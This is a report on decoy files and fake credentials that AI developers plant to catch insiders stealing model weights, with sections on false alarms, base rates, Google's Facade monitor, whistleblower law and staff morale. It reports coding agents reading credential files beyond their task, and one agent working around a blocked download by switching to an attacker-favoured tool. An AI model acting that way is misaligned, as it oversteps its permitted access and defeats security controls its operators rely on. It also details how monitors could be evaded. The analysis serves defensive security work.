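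A decoy alert that counts as a success in a hospital can be a false alarm at an AI developer. Hospitals want to catch staff who open records out of curiosity, because looking is itself the offense. A developer trying to catch model thieves has no use for an alert about a curious engineer, who may have broken no rule. Hospital staff look despite the risk of being fired, so researchers whose employer encourages them to browse will presumably look at least as readily. But they may be less tempted, because most people find a model checkpoint less interesting than a celebrity's medical history.

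### Software that reads everything

Software can set off far more alerts than people do. A backup job that reads a whole store every night will touch all 50 decoys in it, which makes 18,250 contacts a year. Search indexers do the same, and then make the decoys easier for people to find. Secret scanners, which look for passwords left in code, also read every file, and some test whether each key they find works.

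AI developers also run research pipelines that pick up files automatically. Suppose a script tests every new checkpoint overnight and posts the scores on a page everyone can see. It would load the decoy checkpoint from the earlier example and, because that checkpoint produces gibberish, rank it last on the page.

Security teams can list most of these programs in advance. AI coding agents are harder to plan for because they choose which files to read as they work, and they usually run under an engineer's own account. Roleke, a developer who blogs about these tools, complains that they tend to read files containing passwords even when the task doesn't involve passwords.

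Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, reported the same problem in July 2026. It wrote that coding agents on engineers' laptops "read everything they can reach, including canaries", its word for decoys. Its customers kept asking whether a developer's agent or an attacker's had set off an alert. This is good evidence that staff agents trigger decoys, but Tracebit gave no count and sells a product that sorts such alerts.

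Tracebit ran hostile AI agents 951 times against a cloud environment containing decoys. Of those that gained administrator access, 95.9% touched a decoy before doing anything critical. An engineer's agent isn't trying to break in, so its rate should be lower, but nobody has published a comparable test of agents doing ordinary work.

Ordinary detection rules provide more detailed evidence. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* analyzes coding agents' actions that the security company's Windows software blocked during a week in June 2026 under rules written for human attackers. Rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2% of the blocks, measured by the number of machines affected. In one case, an agent automating a web browser decrypted the browser's stored data, and Sophos considered this almost certainly harmless. The 56.2% figure does not measure how often agents trigger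 the rules, and Sophos writes that the shift is not yet large.

Sophos also describes an agent that tried to install Python from the official website. When the security software blocked its download command, it tried several variations and then switched to another tool that attackers favor. An agent that is equally persistent with credentials might try a decoy key just because the real one had failed. An alert triggered by the key's use would then point to an engineer who had never seen the key.

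A researcher is also more likely to trigger a decoy when an agent reads many files for her. In the earlier store of 10,000 files, her chance of hitting one is about 10% if she opens 20 files herself and about 87% if she asks an agent to summarize everything on a topic and it reads 400.

Some security teams may want these alerts. Thinkst (2026), another decoy vendor, offers a fake configuration file meant to catch an "overly-curious agent". The file lists an outside service for coding agents to use, and an agent that connects to the service triggers an alert. Zeltser (2026), in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, suggests using decoys to spot unapproved agents, or approved ones that exceed their limits. A company should know if an agent is doing that, but the alert is a false alarm for a team trying to find a human thief.

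### When a near-zero rate is plausible

Vendors often say that decoys cause almost no false alarms. Tracebit promises "a near-zero false-positive rate" in a guide to the technology. Fidelis Security makes its claim on the condition that "no legitimate user ever touches a fake asset", which is also Spitzner's premise.

That condition is realistic in some places, such as a cloud account that runs a company's website. Programs do nearly all the routine reading there, and each one requests the same few passwords every time. If the security team adds a fake password to the list, no program will request it and few people will have reason to look at it.

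*CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys* (Zorz, 2026) summarizes guidance on decoys that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in September 2026. CISA advises that touching a decoy should be distinct from normal behavior. One of its examples, a fake administrator password that nobody should use, would meet that test almost anywhere. Another, a spreadsheet called "Project_Metrics.xlsx" on a shared drive, might meet it at a water company where each employee uses a few familiar folders. At an AI developer, somebody would probably open the spreadsheet in the first week, because researchers routinely look for project metrics.

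"Near-zero" can also mean low compared with other security tools. Fidelis Security cites Ponemon Institute research in which the average security team received 22,111 alerts a week, about 9,854 of them false. Two innocent decoy alerts a week would add little to that load, but two researchers would still have to explain themselves. Since thieves are rare, even a low rate of innocent triggers can mean that most decoy alerts are innocent.

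Large trials have not settled how often honest researchers trigger decoys. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre ran a pilot with 121 organizations and 14 suppliers of decoys and related tools. The centre found that results were hard to measure and that organizations needed good data and context to get "insight rather than noise", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*.

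### Files that leave by accident

Honest people take confidential files out of the company too, sometimes without knowing it. Reacting only when a decoy leaves the company, and not when someone opens it, can therefore still flag honest people.

In July 2026, Apple sued over trade secrets that it says former employees now at OpenAI stole. More than 400 former Apple employees work there, and before the suit, Apple's lawyers had told some of them in stern letters that they had confidential Apple material. The Information reported in August, citing people familiar with the matter, that many of them had access to it because of an Apple policy, not because they were trying to steal anything. Apple removed people from most of its systems when they resigned, but they could still open files that colleagues had shared with them.

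The cause was Apple's file-sharing service, iCloud. Apple encouraged employees to mix their personal and work accounts, according to *Le partage de fichiers via iCloud d'Apple a permis à d'anciens employés*, a French summary of the report, so some former employees could see confidential files, including updated versions, long after they left.

Apple maintains that real theft also occurred. In August, it said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. Both accounts could be true, because a careless policy can leave files with hundreds of people, a few of whom misuse them.

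If one of those shared files had been a decoy with a beacon, the alert would have shown someone opening a confidential Apple document at home, months after joining a competitor. That would look very suspicious, but the person might have tapped on an old file while looking for a photo. Before a developer treats data leaving the company as strong evidence, it has to make sure that its own sharing and syncing tools don't send the data out.

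### What it costs to reduce false alarms

An organization can cut innocent alerts in several ways, but each also lets some thieves escape.

**Foreign-language decoys.** Voris and colleagues suggested translating decoys into a foreign language so that staff would recognize them at once, but they expected some innocent contact to continue. One reason is that a researcher usually has to open a file to see what language it is in, which sets off any sensor that reacts to opening. Translating the file name as well would warn her before she opened the file, but it would also warn a thief. A sensor that reacts only when text leaves the organization avoids this problem, but it will still flag a researcher who pastes a page into an online translator to find out what it is.

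Automatic translation can also fail to hide where the text came from. Voris and colleagues passed web articles through up to five languages, translated them back into English and searched for the first sentence. One of the five articles, about the Stuxnet computer worm, stayed in Google's top ten results after every translation, so a thief could have found the original and realized that the document was a decoy. Foreign languages also don't stop software from triggering decoys by accident, because backup jobs copy files regardless of language and a coding agent can read Icelandic about as easily as English.

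Putting decoys where thieves look but colleagues rarely do, as Zeltser also advises, is probably the easiest way to reduce false alarms. However, these decoys miss traitors who steal only from their own projects. Honest people may also have to read folders that nobody has opened for years, for example if a company merges two storage systems or its lawyers need old files for a court case.

**Exempting known software.** Whoever runs backup jobs could use them to read decoys undetected if those jobs are exempt from alerts. If the search indexer skips decoys, a traitor may notice that a file in a folder never appears in the search results and suspect it is a decoy.

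Coding agents are worse candidates for an exemption. Tracebit lets a company list its approved agents, labels alerts from those agents, and configures the agents to avoid decoys. But if the security team treats alerts labeled "approved" as less serious, a traitor can ask an approved agent to do the searching. Configuring agents to avoid decoys can also expose the decoys. For example, Zeltser recommends adding a fake service to an agent's configuration and listing it as disabled in the settings, so that the owner's agent won't connect to it. This works well on a personal machine, but if the settings are in a shared repository, any colleague can read the list of disabled services.

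Tracebit has also begun adding text to some decoys that triggers an AI agent's safety rules, so that an attacking agent stops mid-task. It encodes the text so that "a colleague who stumbles across the canary sees nothing alarming". An honest engineer's agent that decoded the text could stop too, and the engineer would spend an afternoon working out why.

Alerting only when someone uses a decoy key would avoid most alerts from searching and curiosity, but it would miss a thief who never tries the key. An engineer who tests a suspicious key, a scanner that does the same, or a persistent coding agent would still trigger false alerts.

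For a research store, combining decoy placement with alerts on use looks like the best compromise. The developer would get few false alarms, and the decoys would catch mainly thieves who explore and try what they find.

### When a colleague believes the fake

A false alarm takes some of an honest researcher's time and worries her. If nobody follows it up, using the decoy she found may harm her much more.

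WE-FORGE, a system from Dartmouth College, makes convincing fakes of technical documents, such as patents for new drugs. It picks out the important concepts in a document, finds related concepts for each, and swaps in one of them at random. A single patent can contain over 1,000 concepts with up to 20 possible replacements each, so the system can make many fakes from one original. V.S. Subrahmanian, who led the work, describes the fakes as similar enough to the original to be plausible but different enough to be incorrect, according to SciTechDaily's *Cybersecurity Researchers Build a Better "Canary Trap"* (2021).

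The Dartmouth team showed real and fake patents to graduate students in computer science and chemistry, who found the fakes highly believable. Subrahmanian wants the fakes to make theft expensive. According to Scientific American's *AI Creates False Documents That Fake Out Hackers*, a thief who stole a drug formula might have to check every version in detail and could end up investing in "dead-end recipes".

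The students were reading about their own fields, as a company's researchers would be. If they believed the fakes, an honest colleague who finds one in a shared folder probably will too, and she may be the one who pursues the dead end. WE-FORGE can take suggestions from the original's author, who would then at least know about the fake. But every author who helps is another insider who can recognize decoys.

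Suppose an AI developer plants a version of a training recipe with a few settings changed. A researcher on another team tries it on 256 chips for a week, using about 43,000 chip-hours, or $86,000 at $2 an hour. The model turns out badly, so she reports that the method does not work at that size. Two other teams read her report and drop the real method, which would have worked. Telling her later that the recipe was a decoy won't undo those decisions unless someone traces everyone who relied on her report.

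A fake dataset can do similar damage if a pipeline adds it to the training data, and a fake table of test scores can make a good new model look like a failure. AI agents make this more likely. An agent that reads 400 files and writes a two-page summary may include a number from a decoy without saying which file it came from. Someone could then use the number without ever opening the decoy.

Hospitals faced a similar problem with fake patient records. In the HealthLeaders article, Nichols warned against creating these records in a way that might affect actuarial research, which uses patient data to estimate costs and risks. Nichols also advised planning a secure way to remove them.

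Some decoys do less harm because they fail quickly. The checkpoint full of random numbers wastes an hour, while a recipe with slightly wrong settings can waste months. A developer that only wants an alert doesn't need the second kind. It should also keep decoys out of any folder that feeds a training pipeline, and promptly tell any researcher who opens a decoy she might believe. Telling her will usually expose the decoy, but replacing it costs far less than wasting a week on 256 chips.

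## What does an alert prove, and what should follow?

An alert shows that an account touched a decoy. That is usually weak evidence that the account's owner is a thief, because thieves are rare and honest people touch decoys too.

### The base-rate problem

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains that when software reports a computer break-in, people judge the alarm by the software's accuracy and forget how rare break-ins are. It uses the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. In a city of a million people, the test would flag 99 of the 100 who are sick and 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

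Bayes' rule corrects for this. With M for malicious, H for honest and A for an alert, the chance that a person who set off an alert is malicious is:

P(M | A) = P(A | M) × P(M) / [P(A | M) × P(M) + P(A | H) × P(H)]

The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them at an AI developer. If 3 of 3,000 staff are malicious, and 50% of the malicious staff and 2% of the honest staff open a decoy over a year, the decoys flag an average of 1.5 malicious people and about 60 honest ones. About 2.4% of those flagged are then malicious.

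Now suppose the alert goes off only when someone uses a decoy credential, which 30% of malicious staff and 0.05% of honest staff do. The developer can expect to flag 0.9 malicious people and 1.5 honest ones. About 38% of those flagged are then malicious, but this alert catches fewer malicious people.

The improvement comes entirely from the drop in false alarms. Even if the first kind of alert caught all three thieves, the malicious share would be only 4.8%. Axelsson reached a similar conclusion about a small computer network with a million log records and two break-ins a day. Even a detector that caught every break-in would have to limit false alarms to about one in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

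The result also depends heavily on the base rate. The table keeps everyone's behavior the same and changes only the number of thieves.

| Malicious people among 3,000 staff | Share of flagged people who are malicious, if opening a decoy sets off the alert | Same share, if only using a decoy credential does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 17% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 38% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 67% |
| 30 | 20% | 86% |

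A developer is unlikely to know which row it is in, and counting alerts will hardly help, because the developer would flag about 60 people a year for opening decoys if it employed no thieves and about 61 if it employed three.

Someone who triggers an alert is much more likely to be malicious if they were already under suspicion. In the example, opening a decoy multiplies the odds that someone is malicious by 25 (50% divided by 2%), and using a credential multiplies them by 600. If other evidence has already put the chance at one in five, opening a decoy raises it to 86%. This is part of why Rippling's test was informative. The calculation works only if the earlier evidence is unrelated to the reasons honest people open decoys, so it fails for a researcher who came under suspicion because she searches widely.

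False alarms also make the people who answer them trust alerts less. Axelsson cites research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggests that most stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. Security experts have long known that the best time for a burglar to tackle an alarm system is during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. A traitor could likewise wait for a week when the company is moving its files to new storage and setting off many decoys in the process.

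### Two alerts from the same person

Waiting for a second contact, as in Mehrani and colleagues' model, could raise the share of investigated staff who are malicious. Suppose the developer plants two sets of decoys, each opened by 50% of malicious staff and 2% of honest staff in a year, and investigates only people who open a decoy from both. If the two events were independent, 25% of malicious staff and 0.04% of honest staff would do so. The expected numbers would be 0.75 malicious people and 1.2 honest ones, so the malicious share would rise from 2.4% to 38%.

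But the events are not independent, because some people explore much more than others. Suppose 5% of honest staff browse widely and have a 30% chance of opening a decoy from each set, while the other 95% have about a 0.5% chance. The average is still 2%, but 9% of the 150 or so who browse widely will open decoys from both sets. That is 13 or 14 honest people instead of 1.2, so only about 5% of the people who open decoys from both sets are malicious.

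Thieves may differ in the same way. If half of them search everywhere and always find both sets, and the other half never search, then 1.5 thieves will be flagged twice and the malicious share rises to 10%, still far below 38%. Nearly all the honest people left on the list are keen explorers, whom a research organization presumably wants to keep.

A second contact with a decoy is stronger evidence if it has a different cause from the first. Ten decoy checkpoints opened by one script count as one event. If the person who opened a decoy also used a fake key from an unrelated system, a habit of browsing would not explain both.

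### Google's alternative

The same arithmetic applies to behavioral monitoring. The best-documented system at a company that develops AI is Google's Facade, in use since 2018. It scores each access by how well the person and the resource fit together (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, *Facade*, 2024).

Facade represents a person mainly by their coworkers: who they meet, whose code they review, and who shares their manager or budget. It represents a document by the people who have opened it. One neural network turns the person into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the document. The further apart the two lists are, the higher the access scores for suspicion. A payroll clerk who opens a chip plan gets a much higher score than a chip designer who opens the same plan.

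Google had too few real thefts to train the system on, so it made artificial ones. It took real accesses from its logs and swapped the people, pairing Alice's background with a document that Bob had opened. The networks learned to tell the real pairs from the swapped ones. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this training ranks accesses by the ratio:

P(access, person) / [P(access) × P(person)]

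The lower the ratio, the more suspicious the access. An access is therefore suspicious only if it is rarer for that kind of person than for others, not just because it is rare for everyone.

To test Facade, 15 Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. Some targeted AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. They used their ordinary access and took nothing out of the company. The researchers then checked how highly Facade ranked them against everyone else at Google.

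The published false-alarm rates are very low, but they need careful reading:

- For single events, the rate was as low as 0.0003%. Google records about 10 billion events a year, even after removing duplicates, so analysts would have to check about 80 events a day to reach the most suspicious one in the test.
- For people, the rate was below 0.01% a day, which means ten audits a day in a workforce of more than 100,000. Over a year, that adds up to 3,650 audits, or nearly 4% of the workforce if each audit covers a different person. The invented rate for opening decoys was 2% a year.

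With ten audits a day, Facade found three or four of the 15 mock thieves. If the audits continued throughout the two weeks, there were about 140, and 2% to 3% of them found a thief. That is about the same share as for people who open a decoy in the example, although mock thieves made up a much smaller part of Google's workforce. The Facade result is also a measurement, though it assumes that an analyst who audits a thief always recognizes one.

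Most of the people audited are honest, but they need never find out. An analyst can often settle the matter by reading logs.

### What decoys add to monitoring

Facade has gaps that decoys can partly fill. One is that it ignores the first access to any resource, because there are no earlier readers to compare the person with. Facade may therefore give no score to the first person who opens a decoy. But if the log includes the engineer who made the decoy, Facade will compare the first reader with that engineer, and an ordinary researcher may wrongly appear anomalous.

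Facade also does not cover AI agents that have their own accounts, since they have no meetings or managers, but a decoy raises an alert whether a person or an agent touches it. Facade does not distinguish between viewing, running and sharing a file, whereas the use of a decoy credential is informative because of what the person did with it.

A patient traitor could also try to look like a member of another team by arranging meetings with its staff or reviewing their code. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that coworkers would notice this odd behavior. Decoys do not depend on coworkers noticing, because the traitor's meetings do not affect whether opening a decoy sets off an alert.

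However, decoys cannot replace monitoring of real files. Someone who opens 400 genuine documents from another team and no fakes will trigger no decoy alert, but Facade may rate the activity as highly unusual. A score like Facade's can also help a security team judge a decoy alert by showing whether the person often works with the team that owns the folder. But the score and the alert often have a common cause, as with Ben Salem's search signal, so the security team should not treat them as independent.

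Like decoys, Facade is weak against a traitor who steals from their own project. Kantchelian and colleagues write that it is unsuitable for detecting misuse of files directly relevant to a person's work, and that Google relies on other defenses for this.

Facade also offers two useful rules for handling groups of alerts. The first is to count similar actions by the same person roughly once. Facade clusters a person's recent actions and adds up the highest score from each cluster, so repeating the same kind of access adds little. The second is to discount events that several similar people cause at about the same time. If four members of a team open the same decoy in one afternoon, somebody probably posted a link to it. A traitor who suspects they have just opened a decoy could post such a link on purpose, so the security team should still check who opened it first.

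### From an alert to a decision

How strongly to respond depends on what a mistake would cost as well as on the chance of guilt. Let p be the chance that the person is a thief, L the loss that an action would prevent if they are, and C the cost of taking that action against an honest person. The action is worthwhile if:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose acting would prevent a loss of $1 million. Holding a file transfer for an hour might cost an honest researcher $500 of time, so it is worthwhile if p is above 0.05%. Suspending an honest researcher might cost $100,000 in lost work and goodwill, so it is worthwhile only if p is above about 9%. In the earlier example, opening a decoy (2.4%) would justify the hold but not the suspension. Using a decoy credential (38%) might justify both. Neither alert would justify dismissal, because a suspension already stops the theft and most people flagged are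 innocent.

The team should first check whether software, rather than a person, triggered the alert. Suppose the decoy was loaded from the account of the researcher who was looking for last spring's checkpoint. The log may show that the request came from a backup job or a coding agent. If it was an agent, the team can check what she had asked it to do.

Next, the team should look at what happened before and after the alert. Perhaps she searched for the old project's name, read the headers of thirty checkpoints, loaded one into a test job on the company's own machines and sent nothing outside. That fits an ordinary search. It would be more worrying if she had gone straight to the release folder at night, copied everything in it and connected an external drive.

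This step can change the odds considerably. Suppose 40% of the malicious people who open a decoy, and 1% of the honest ones, have also just copied a large amount of real material to an unapproved place. That leaves 0.6 malicious people and 0.6 honest ones a year, so the chance of guilt rises from 2.4% to 50%. An investigation is then justified, although half the people investigated will be innocent.

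If the logs show nothing worse than an odd choice of file, someone should ask the person who opened it a short, friendly question. "What were you looking for when you loaded this checkpoint?" is better than "Why did you access a restricted file?" Asking is a reasonable default because about 40 honest people open a decoy for every malicious one in the example, although it reveals the decoy and could warn a malicious insider. After someone uses a decoy credential, the team has more reason to save the logs and hold outgoing transfers before it talks to anyone.

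A formal investigation should require evidence beyond the alert, such as files found outside the company, payment from a competitor, or an explanation that the logs contradict. Forgetting why one opened a file is not such evidence, since few people can remember that after three weeks. When the team accepts an explanation, it should close the case and keep the alert out of the person's employment record.

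Wrongly suspecting someone can do serious harm. If a company suspends a researcher for suspected theft, her colleagues may hear about it and never quite forget it, even if the company clears her. A researcher on a US work visa who loses her job generally has no more than 60 days to find another employer or leave the country. New staff may also set off more decoys than others because they are still learning where things are. Google checks that certain categories of employee are not over-represented among the people Facade flags, and a decoy program could run the same check.

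Similar mistakes have occurred in other workplaces. *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of a California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans to grade drivers' safety. The cameras penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, which led some to lose a bonus. The system recorded a real event but attributed it to the wrong person. A security team makes a similar mistake if it treats a search by an agent as theft by the agent's owner.

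The governor signed that bill, SB 947, into law on September 30, 2026, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). From July 1, 2027, employers in California may not discipline or dismiss workers based solely on an automated decision system. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that an employer relying primarily on such a system may use its result only if a person corroborates it with other information, such as work products or interviews. The worker is also entitled to a notice and, on request, a description of the data about them that the system used.

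It is not clear whether a decoy alert counts as the output of such a system. An existing definition in California law covers scores, classifications and recommendations derived from machine learning, statistics or data analytics, but not antivirus software or tools that manage access. A simple rule that fires when someone reads a file may fall outside that definition. A score like Facade's, or an AI agent's report on the alert, seems much closer to what the law is meant to cover. Either way, a developer that follows the steps above will have most of the corroboration it needs.

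### Leaving bait and inducing misconduct

A decoy, such as a fake key left in a departed manager's folder, gives people an opportunity to do something wrong. An organization goes further and induces wrongdoing if it urges, pressures or pays them to do it, for example by sending an engineer a message from a fake recruiter who offers $200,000 for a checkpoint.

Many cases fall in between. A tempting file name is still bait. A message in a busy chat channel that reads "this key gets you extra computing time, use it while it lasts" is close to an invitation. If the message appears to come from a manager, it is practically an instruction, and acting on it shows only that a person follows instructions.

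In US law, entrapment is a defense against criminal charges when government agents induce someone to commit a crime they were not already inclined to commit. It generally does not apply to a private employer acting alone, but it could become relevant if a developer plans an operation with the FBI.

Inducement also makes an alert weaker evidence of malice. Suppose the message about extra computing time doubles the share of malicious staff who use the decoy credential, from 30% to 60%, but raises the share of honest staff who do so from 0.05% to 1%. The developer will now flag 1.8 malicious people and 30 honest ones, so the malicious share of those flagged falls from 38% to under 6%.

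Rippling's "d-defectors" letter avoided most of this problem because it did not ask O'Brien to look for the channel or offer him anything for doing so. A developer can test any decoy by asking whether a person with no plan to steal would have to do something clearly wrong before the alert goes off.

### Whistleblowers

An employee may also open, copy and send out a decoy because they believe it is evidence that their employer is breaking the law. This can look exactly like theft to a security team.

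Suppose a developer plants a memo titled "Stolen weights: decision not to report". An engineer finds it, copies it and sends it to California's attorney general. She has done nearly everything the team would expect of a thief, but she may have acted lawfully.

Her main protection would come from SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most powerful AI models. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, including unauthorized copying of model weights that causes injury or loss of property. If the memo were real, it could well describe a violation.

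The law's whistleblower section, as FindLaw reproduces it, protects "covered employees" who report a violation of the law's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. They must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows such a violation or danger. A developer that designed a memo to be believable would struggle to argue that the engineer was unreasonable to believe it.

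LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, identifies several limits:

- Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This could mean a small safety team or, on a broad reading, anyone who works on information security.
- A catastrophic risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
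- Contractors are not protected, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behavior.

Other employees still have some protection. An older California law covers any employee who tells a government agency, or someone at the company with authority over them, about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, including SB 53. Neither law covers an employee who sends the memo to a competitor. SB 53 also does not list journalists among the people a covered employee may report to. Its whistleblower section mentions disclosing information but not searching for it or copying files, so a court might have to decide how much of the engineer's conduct it protects.

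Decoys could also undermine anonymous reporting. SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give covered employees a way to report dangers internally and anonymously. If an employee attaches a file containing a beacon or canary-trap wording unique to that employee, the company can work out who sent the report. The people who receive these reports should therefore be separate from those who run the decoys and should not pass on the attachments.

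If the company retaliates, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. LawAI notes that the state's fine is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large developer, but the employee can also sue for damages and ask a court to block the retaliation.

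A decoy alert could give a company just such a reason. In the example, about 60 honest people open decoys every year, so after five years the company might have alerts on file for up to 300 of its 3,000 staff. If one of them then criticizes its safety practices, a manager could cite the old alert as the reason for dismissal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how hard it already is to prove retaliation, using the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her concerns had nothing to do with it.

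SB 947 also bars employers from using an automated decision system to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights", as quoted in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). This ban would seem to cover a system that searches staff activity for likely whistleblowers so that the company can punish them.

Federal protection was still a proposal in August 2026. Sayidali and colleagues favor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law and the danger falls short of SB 53's threshold. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, including for contractors, as an amendment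 to the annual defense bill.

A developer can avoid most of these problems by never planting decoys that look like evidence of wrongdoing, such as hidden safety results, unreported incidents or lies to regulators. A fake product plan would interest a thief at least as much and give a whistleblower no reason to copy it. If a decoy leaves the company, a lawyer who does not report to the employee's managers should find out where it went before anyone confronts the employee. The company should follow the same written steps for every alert and delete alerts it has explained, so that nobody can use them later against a critic.

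## How do decoys affect trust and morale?

No published study appears to have measured how employees feel about decoys. The closest, *Behavioral study of users when interacting with active honeytokens*, examined how people behave when they handle fake records, but not what they think of an employer that plants them. Any answer has to be inferred from practices that resemble decoys to varying degrees.

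Police integrity tests are probably the closest parallel to decoys. Investigators stage a chance to steal, such as a lost wallet with cash in it, and watch what an officer does. Like a decoy, the test is a hidden fake meant to expose dishonest staff. But police officers hold unusual powers and may expect their employer to test them, while machine learning engineers may not expect this. Officers' reactions are therefore an uncertain guide to how engineers would react to decoys.

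In a simulated phishing test, an employer sends staff a fake scam email and records who clicks. Like a decoy, the email is a disguised fake, but its purpose is to find people who are easy to fool rather than people who steal. Ordinary monitoring resembles decoys least, because it records real work without tricking anyone, but researchers have by far the most data on it.

### Fake emails and real apologies

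On December 14, 2020, GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, sent hundreds of employees a fake offer of a $650 holiday bonus as a security test. In the email, the company said it could not hold its annual party and wanted to show its appreciation, according to The Copper Courier. About 500 people clicked. Two days later they learned that the offer was a test and that they had failed it. GoDaddy apologized, telling reporters that the test copied real attacks but that the company needed to be more sensitive, CBS News reported.

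On a Sunday in August 2024, the security team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, sent staff a phishing test disguised as an "emergency notification" that a colleague had caught Ebola. The campus health center posted a correction the same day (UCSC's *Phishing email with misleading health information* (2024)). On Monday the university's security chief apologized for causing panic and for "potentially undermining trust in public health messaging", according to Lookout, a local news site.

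Alicia Riley, a professor there who studies deaths from infectious disease, realized the email was fake and reported it. The reply began with "Good news" and congratulated her on spotting a simulated phishing email. Riley was still angry, and asked what kind of sick joke it was.

In a more recent case, a Canadian health board sent hundreds of employees a fake offer of paid leave. It later apologized to employees, physicians and union representatives, and promised to review how it designs future tests. ITPro's *‘They risk damaging confidence’* describes that case and another in which British police officers objected to a phishing test their force sent a week after announcing a restructure with likely compulsory redundancies.

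These cases cannot show how often hidden tests do harm, because employers run phishing tests routinely and reporters write about the ones that go wrong. But they do show that bait about money, illness, time off or jobs causes trouble. Decoys about the same subjects are tempting, but they offend more people than a fake cloud key does. One of the decoys that Ben Salem's mock thieves were most likely to open contained medical test results, and a file called "layoffs_draft" would attract worried employees for the same reason that the GoDaddy email did.

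Research on how staff feel about phishing tests agrees with the news stories. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a review, reports that most employees who learned they had fallen for a simulated attack felt shocked, surprised or even angry at themselves. If their employer then reprimands them, some may direct that anger at the employer for deceiving them. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) cites earlier work linking the tests to stress and to feeling judged or shamed. It adds that employees who dislike the tests may boycott them by making mistakes on purpose.

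Researchers could undermine decoys by opening them deliberately. If 30 of them each opened one suspected decoy a week as a protest or a joke, the security team would get 1,560 extra alerts a year. In the earlier example of a developer with 3,000 staff, honest people set off about 60 a year.

CREST, a British center for research on security threats, points out that nobody had directly tested some of the claims that phishing tests damage trust, and that critics often ignore whether an employer uses the tests to teach people or to punish them.

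That distinction matters even more for decoys. Opening a decoy is probably a worse experience than failing a phishing test, because it makes someone look like a possible thief rather than merely gullible. But a phishing test goes to the whole staff, while only 2% of honest employees in the earlier example open a decoy in a year. Whether the other 98% mind will depend largely on what they hear from the 2%, and they would hear about a false accusation first.

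### What monitoring does to people

Two groups of psychologists have each combined the results of dozens of studies on electronic monitoring at work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), a draft they later revised, covers 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covers 70 samples. The table gives the correlations they found between monitoring and several outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

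| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Performance | 0.05 overall; 0.11 for task performance | −0.01 |
| Feeling that privacy has been invaded | 0.34 | – |
| Counterproductive behavior, such as loafing or mistreating colleagues | – | 0.09 |

Most of these effects are small. With a correlation of 0.19, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring had no effect. With a correlation of 0.11, the figure is 56%. Monitoring is associated with more stress in both analyses, but their results differ on whether it helps people do their tasks.

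Neither analysis is about decoys, and the people studied mostly did very different work from research staff. Siegel and colleagues note that field studies of monitoring have concentrated on call centers, where work is highly standardized. They also conclude that laboratory studies probably understate the effects on people in real jobs.

The purpose of the monitoring seems to matter. Ravid and colleagues put monitoring for performance appraisal, loss prevention and profit into one category, and found a correlation of −0.20 with workers' attitudes. The correlation was 0.05 for monitoring that documents work or protects people and organizations from harm. A decoy could belong in either category. The security team may see it as protecting the company from harm, but a researcher who has just had to explain why she opened a file will probably see it as loss prevention, with herself as a suspect.

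Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, report a more worrying result. They surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those under monitoring were substantially more likely to steal office equipment, damage property, ignore instructions and work slowly on purpose. Employers might simply monitor people who already break rules, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which 200 other employees did a series of tasks. They told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and that half cheated more than the others when both groups had the chance.

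Thiel and colleagues suggest that monitored people feel less responsible for their own behavior because someone else seems to be in charge of it. The effect shrank when the experimenter treated participants respectfully and paid them the promised reward. Their article gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether the difference was large enough to worry an employer. They also acknowledge that monitoring has deterred theft by restaurant workers, which is closer to stealing a model than cheating on a short task is.

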